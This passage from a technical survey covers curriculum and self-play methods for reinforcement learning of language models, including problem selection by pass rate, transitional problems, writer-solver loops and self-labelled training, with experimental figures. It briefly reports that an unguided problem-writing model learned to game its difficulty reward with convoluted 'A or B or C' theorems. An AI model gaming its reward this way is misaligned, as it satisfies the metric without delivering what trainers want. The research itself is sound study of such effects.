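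The small differences between methods that used equal compute in Sha and colleagues' experiment are probably noise. In a larger test with 16 runs per method, they compared ThinkPrior with the same selector without the initial estimates. ThinkPrior cut the share of uniform groups, which give no training signal, by 55% early in training, but this did not clearly improve accuracy, at least over 60 steps. Its MATH500 accuracy was 0.7 points higher, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5, which implies that individual runs vary by about 4 points.

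Adding ThinkPrior to dynamic sampling reduced the number of rollouts from 8,256 to 7,381 with no change in average MATH500 accuracy. But the initial estimates took 4,000 rollouts from the smaller model to save 875 from the larger one. If the compute per rollout is proportional to model size, the estimates use about twice as much compute as one run saves, so they reduce total compute only if the trainer reuses them in several runs.

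*Beyond Normalization* (2026) avoids this preparation by estimating the model's accuracy on each problem from a quantity that its training method already learns. It then selects the problems with estimates closest to 0.5.

### Transitional problems

Existing models can also be used to measure a problem's difficulty. *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from weakest to strongest by overall accuracy and looks for transitional problems, which every model below a certain level fails and every model at or above it solves. With four models, a problem that only the two strongest solve is transitional at the third level. The method excludes a problem that only the second and fourth models solve, because the second may have succeeded by luck or a shortcut.

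The series can consist of models of different sizes, checkpoints from one training run, or one model with different numbers of worked examples in its prompt. Inamdar and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to identify 5,442 transitional problems among 6,500 from GSM8K. They then trained weaker models on the levels above their own, from easiest to hardest.

This order beat both random and hard-to-easy orders of the same problems. In most tests it also beat random sampling from the full dataset, though one 0.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either. The method also worked for Maia-2, a chess network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. When Maia-2 was trained on one level of puzzles at a time, training on the level just above its own almost always produced the largest gain on test problems from that higher level. This may be partly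 because the training and test problems had the same difficulty.

These findings differ from those of Mordig and colleagues, who found that the order of training problems made almost no difference in RL. Inamdar and colleagues did not use RL, and their mathematics runs lasted only about 10 to 15 steps. Their supervised chess training gave Maia-2 the best move in every position, so it could learn even from positions where it would never have found that move itself. In RL, a transitional problem just above the model's level may still give no signal.

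Transitional problems can show which of a model's unsolved problems are closest to its current ability, but only if a stronger model already solves them. PAIRED has a similar limitation. If a problem is solvable but the learner never solves it, the true regret is high, but PAIRED estimates zero regret if the second agent fails too.

### Selection and unsolved problems

On an unsolved problem, the variance, the measured learning progress and the average absolute advantage are all practically zero. A pass-rate filter discards all of the problem's rollouts. SEC never reduces a category's probability to zero, so it still occasionally samples unsolved problems, but it usually gets no signal from them.

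Some selectors may also keep skipping a problem after it has become solvable. ThinkPrior updates its estimate only for problems it selects. Its formula gives a problem that the smaller model failed in all 16 attempts an initial 0.1% expected chance of a mixed group, compared with 89% for one solved in half the attempts. The larger model may be able to solve the first problem, or may learn to through transfer, but ThinkPrior is unlikely to select it and update the estimate. Occasionally retesting skipped problems would correct this but require more rollouts.

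*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) shows that filtering helps little when successes are extremely rare. After supervised training alone, 99.7% of the model's groups on the hardest of three sets of visual Sudoku puzzles had no variation in accuracy. Dynamic sampling would have to draw about 330 groups to find one with a training signal, and larger groups did not solve the problem. RL on the two easier sets made the hardest puzzles learnable, reducing the share of groups without variation to 54.7%.

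To help the model with an unsolved problem B, a selector therefore has to choose other problems that transfer to B. Variance depends only on the pass rate, so ranking by variance gives a related problem and an unrelated one equal priority if the model solves both half the time. DELTA's REGEX and COMPR puzzles would rank about equally by variance, although only REGEX prepared the model for HAS.

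## Can a model write the practice problems it needs?

A selector can only choose among existing problems. If none of them teaches what an unsolved problem requires, someone has to write new ones, and the model could do it. Researchers have tried this with programs, theorems and other problems whose answers software can check, usually by having a model both write and solve the problems.

### Self-play in games

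In self-play, a learner practises against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from random moves with only the rules and no human games to imitate.

Self-play is a curriculum that adjusts its own difficulty. Leaving draws aside, a player beats a copy of itself half the time, whether both are beginners or both are stronger than any human. The pass rate therefore stays near 50%, where the reward varies most.

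AlphaZero also had exact rules for which moves were legal and who had won. Its opponent always matched its strength. Every game produced a result, so even random play gave it something to learn from. A language model that writes mathematics problems has none of these guarantees. Its problems may be false or ambiguous, or so easy or so hard that all the solver's attempts get the same reward.

The writer and the solver also need different goals. If the writer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it could earn the reward every time by writing impossible problems. Methods for language models therefore use asymmetric self-play, which rewards the writer for something other than beating the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work from 2017 and 2018 on navigation and control tasks.

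### The loop of writer and solver

Most methods repeat the same steps.

1. The writer proposes a problem, often after seeing some earlier problems or the target problem.
2. A program checks that the problem is valid and, where the problem needs one, computes the correct answer.
3. The solver makes several attempts, often 8, and a verifier checks them.
4. The solver's pass rate on the problem helps to determine the writer's reward.
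5. RL updates the solver on its attempts and the writer on its problems.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this loop for programming, without any outside training problems. The model writes a program and an input, and running the program gives the output. Before accepting a problem, the trainer runs the code to check that it is safe and always gives the same result. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct a program from examples.

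Writing a problem may be easier than solving it, so a model can set itself problems that it can't reliably solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar difference in difficulty. Its writer states an optimization problem, such as scheduling production, both as a mathematical model and in words. Standard optimization software finds the best value, and the solver has to find that value from the description in words alone.

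Without such software, the answer key is much less reliable. R-Zero, another method from 2025, treats the solver's most common answer as correct, even if the solver reaches it by usually making the same mistake.

### Rewarding difficulty or progress

*Absolute Zero* and R-Zero base the writer's reward on how often the solver succeeds, so that problems of intermediate difficulty get the highest reward. Later methods vary this reward. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, set it to 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Bailey and colleagues use 1 − s but give no reward for problems the solver never solves or for the easiest 30% of each batch. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, count a problem as useful if 1 to 3 of 8 attempts succeed.

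| Successes in 8 attempts | Yoshiyama and colleagues | Bailey and colleagues, if not among the easiest 30% | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like the variance criterion, these rewards take no account of whether a problem helps with the ones that the trainer ultimately wants solved.

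*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAR, a method in which one copy of the model, the teacher, writes practice problems for another copy, the student. The student trains on these problems, and the teacher is rewarded for the student's measured improvement on a separate set of hard problems. The hard problems come from mathematics benchmarks and are ones the model did not solve in 128 attempts.

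This reward measures what the trainer wants, but it takes a lot of compute and is noisy. The student has to train before the teacher can receive any reward, while a difficulty reward needs only a few attempts at each problem. Progress on nearly unsolved problems is also hard to detect. If practice doubles the average pass rate on the hard set from 0.1% to 0.2%, the trainer would need about 12,000 attempts before training and 12,000 after for the difference to reach two standard errors. The teacher's reward can therefore be almost as sparse as the reward on the hard problems.

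A third possibility is to reward features of the problem. Jiang and colleagues score how many variables a problem uses and how closely its constraints depend on one another. They adjust the target for these features using problems of medium difficulty for the current solver, and report that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. The method depends on knowing which features make an optimization problem instructive, and that knowledge may not exist in other fields.

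### Simpler relatives of unsolved theorems

Bailey and colleagues wanted to prove as many as they could of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check a whole proof. Software had translated the theorems from ordinary mathematics, and such translation sometimes makes a statement false. The researchers removed easy theorems and those they could tell were false, but some false ones probably remain, so probably no method could prove them all.

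Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the guide, which judges the writer's problems. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that had already had extensive RL on Lean proofs. In each round:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has never proved, the writer produces one related theorem that should be simpler and help with the target.
2. The solver makes 8 attempts at each target and each new theorem.
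3. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. RL updates the solver on correct proofs of theorems that it proves in at most half of its attempts.
5. RL updates the writer with the product of the difficulty reward and the guide's score.

The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets a score of zero. For example, a relevant theorem (4) with a fairly simple conclusion (1) and no unnecessary assumptions (0) scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in 2 of 8 attempts, the writer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before rescaling within the batch.

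The guide does add some outside help. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules after checking generated problems for flaws, and they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach it the right format. The guide isn't trained further during the run.

For comparison, the best of three RL methods trained on the targets alone proved 1,977 of the 3,323 theorems at least once in 4 million attempts, about 1,200 per theorem. SGS proved about 130 of the remaining 1,346, almost 10%, after 8 million generations.

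The comparison on these 1,346 theorems is biased towards SGS. The researchers selected the theorems that RL had failed to prove, so RL scores zero. SGS also had twice as many generations. Some of the new proofs could be due to luck, as with any set of problems selected because earlier attempts all failed.

Results on the full set are better evidence. SGS kept a higher solve rate than RL at equal numbers of generations, and it took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the highest rate RL was projected to reach. At the run's average number of generations per round, that is under 3 million generations, fewer than RL had already used. Generated problems therefore seem to have helped more than extra attempts at the target problems.

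The size of the advantage is less certain. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and projected that SGS would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, 7% more than RL alone. The measured lead was smaller. SGS proved fewer than 135 of the theorems that RL had missed, so it solved at most about 63.6% of the targets after 8 million generations, compared with 59.5% for RL after 4 million.

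They also report that the seven-billion-parameter model eventually solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version did in 4 attempts at each. By then, the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on the same theorems. This shows what a large training budget can achieve on a fixed set of problems, but not that the smaller model had become better at proving theorems in general.

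### Hard problems that teach nothing

To find out which parts of SGS mattered, Bailey and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time.

| Version | What happened to the generated problems | Result on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Stayed similar to the targets in length and form | Best |
| No guide | Became long and convoluted | Slightly worse |
| Writer not trained | Became too easy as the solver improved | Worse, but better than RL alone |
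| No guide, and writer doesn't see the targets | Many were hard but solvable | No better than RL alone |

The last row is the clearest evidence that intermediate difficulty is not enough. The writer kept producing theorems that the solver could prove some of the time, but practising on them did not help the solver solve the targets.

Without the guide, the writer learned to produce problems that were difficult but not useful. After about 4 million generations, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets. Its conclusions were also nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. Proving such a theorem requires proving only one of the alternatives, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding the right one. The writer produced many more solvable problems than in full SGS, but the solver made less progress on the targets.

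The guide's effect on the final result was small. The projected solve rate was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curve for full SGS to random halves of the data gave projections with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both projections are equally uncertain, the 1.6-point gap is about one standard deviation of the noise in the difference between them. However, SGS with the guide was ahead throughout training, and the growing share of convoluted problems suggests that the gap might widen in a longer run.

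The loop can also stall if the solver either always or never solves most problems, because both outcomes give the writer a reward of zero. This happened when Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a form of RL that compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does. The solver's responses soon lost their variety, the writer stopped learning, and the final solve rate was essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

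Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that SGS solved and found that the related problems became suitable for training more often as SGS came closer to solving a target. We would expect this if the practice helped, but it could also happen if the solver was getting better at proving theorems in general.

### The cost of finding the right difficulty

Models that write practice problems often produce ones that are invalid or have the wrong difficulty. Wolf and colleagues had a four-billion-parameter model write programming puzzles for a three-billion-parameter solver. About two-thirds of the puzzles were valid, and only 10.1% were in the target difficulty range, where the solver succeeds in one to three of 8 attempts.

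RL can improve the puzzle writer, but measuring the reward takes 8 solver attempts per puzzle. A 30-step run used 53,664 attempts and raised the share of puzzles in the target range to 14.0%. This approach is impractical in software engineering, where one attempt can take tens of minutes.

Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activations of a frozen copy of the writer to predict whether a task is in the target range. They trained it on 22,592 solver attempts, collected once, and then used its predictions as the reward. The share of useful puzzles doubled to 20.0%, and the method used less than half as many solver attempts as direct measurement.

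The probe's prediction worked better than the measurement, even though the probe was right only about 65% of the time on balanced data. One likely reason is that 8 attempts give a noisy yes-or-no answer. If a task's true pass rate is 25%, its measured pass rate will fall outside the target range 21% of the time by chance. The probe gives a graded score, which lets RL distinguish among tasks that would all get the same label.

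Training also made the writer's puzzles less varied. The most common topic accounted for 32% of puzzles before training. Afterwards, the most common topic was sorting and order, at about 74%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced that share to 69%, but it also reduced the share of useful puzzles to 17.3%. A solver trained on these puzzles might soon have little left to learn from them. Wolf and colleagues measured how difficult the puzzles were for a fixed solver, but not how much a solver would learn from them.

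### Practice for a single problem

A model that writes practice problems can also focus on a single target. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving olympiad-level theorems in Lean, trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed Gemini model writes the variants. Their version of SGS with an untrained writer applies the same idea to thousands of targets at once. As the solver improved, fewer of the writer's problems were useful, and training became increasingly like RL on the targets alone. This decline may matter less when the writer is much stronger than the solver or can produce a very large number of variants.

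AlphaProof can use Lean to check its attempts at the target problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues wanted a method that works even when answers to the target can't be checked. They tested it on competitive programming, where they could withhold the target's tests during training and use them only to measure the result.

The writer model first drafts a practice problem and a program to solve it. It then rewrites the problem statement to match what the program does and generates test inputs. Running the program on these inputs gives the expected outputs. Each practice problem therefore has a verifier, even though the target problem has none, but the verifier is only as reliable as the program.

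In one example, the target gives a list of numbers and asks, for each number, for the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. The practice problems were:

- Find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list.
- For every divisor, count how many numbers it divides.
- For each number, find its largest divisor that also divides at least K numbers in the list.

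The third practice problem restates the target problem. If a divisor of a number divides at least K numbers in the list, some group of K numbers that includes the original number shares that divisor. A correct program for the practice problem would therefore also solve the target, which suggests that the writer already had most of the necessary knowledge.

The researchers tested test-time self-play with Qwen3-8B on 28 problems that the model solved at least once but in less than 70% of 512 attempts. Self-play improved accuracy by 35 points without a verifier for the target problem, and most of the improvement came within the first 10 of 50 training steps. A full run uses about 19,200 solver attempts for each target, plus the work of writing the practice problems.

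Majority voting is an alternative that takes much less compute. It groups the model's programs by their outputs and picks the largest group. When the correct group was the largest, voting did slightly better than self-play. When an incorrect group was larger, voting did much worse and fell behind self-play. Training on related problems can evidently make a less common correct solution more likely, which voting cannot do.

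But self-play gained almost nothing on the nine problems that the base model solved in at most 10% of attempts. With a verifier, sampling from the base model and keeping the solutions that passed worked slightly better than self-play on these problems. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that self-play makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, an effect known as sharpening in research on RLVR. They leave problems that the model almost never solves for future work.

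SGS had more success with rarely solved problems, possibly because it trained on thousands of targets together and practice for one could help with others. Another possible reason is that it could check proofs of the targets, which allowed RL to reinforce any success as soon as it appeared. The solver in test-time self-play never trains on the target, so it doesn't learn from a lucky success there.

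### When the model checks its own answers

Test-time self-play still relies on running code. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) removed outside checking. The model received a fixed set of problems without answers and had to judge its own solutions. This tests only the checking half of the loop, since the model did not write the problems.

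The problems were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Puzzles with more people are harder. In the basic setup, the model trained on puzzles with 2 or 3 people and was then given puzzles with up to 8.

For each puzzle, the model generated several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. If a large enough share of its judgements agreed, the trainer labelled the solution correct or incorrect accordingly. Otherwise, the trainer discarded it. Training then made solutions labelled correct more likely than those labelled incorrect. For comparison, Qi and colleagues also labelled solutions using the true answers. The table shows accuracy for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

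| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round with its own labels | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds with its own labels | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round with true labels | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round with its own labels, then one with true labels | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

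Training on its own labels improved the model's performance even on puzzles with more people than it had trained on. But three rounds with these labels achieved less than one round with true labels. Ordering the puzzles from easy to hard raised the overall figure only to 44.8%. The last row shows that, with reliable labels, the model could still learn much more from such puzzles, particularly about solving the largest ones.

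Model size made a large difference. A model with one billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. One with 12 billion reached 52.8% when it could revise its solutions using its own feedback, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. A model that can judge solutions well may therefore need little outside checking on puzzles like these. On more varied reasoning problems, gains were modest and performance sometimes fell. All of these figures are pass@1, so they don't show whether any unsolved puzzle became solvable.
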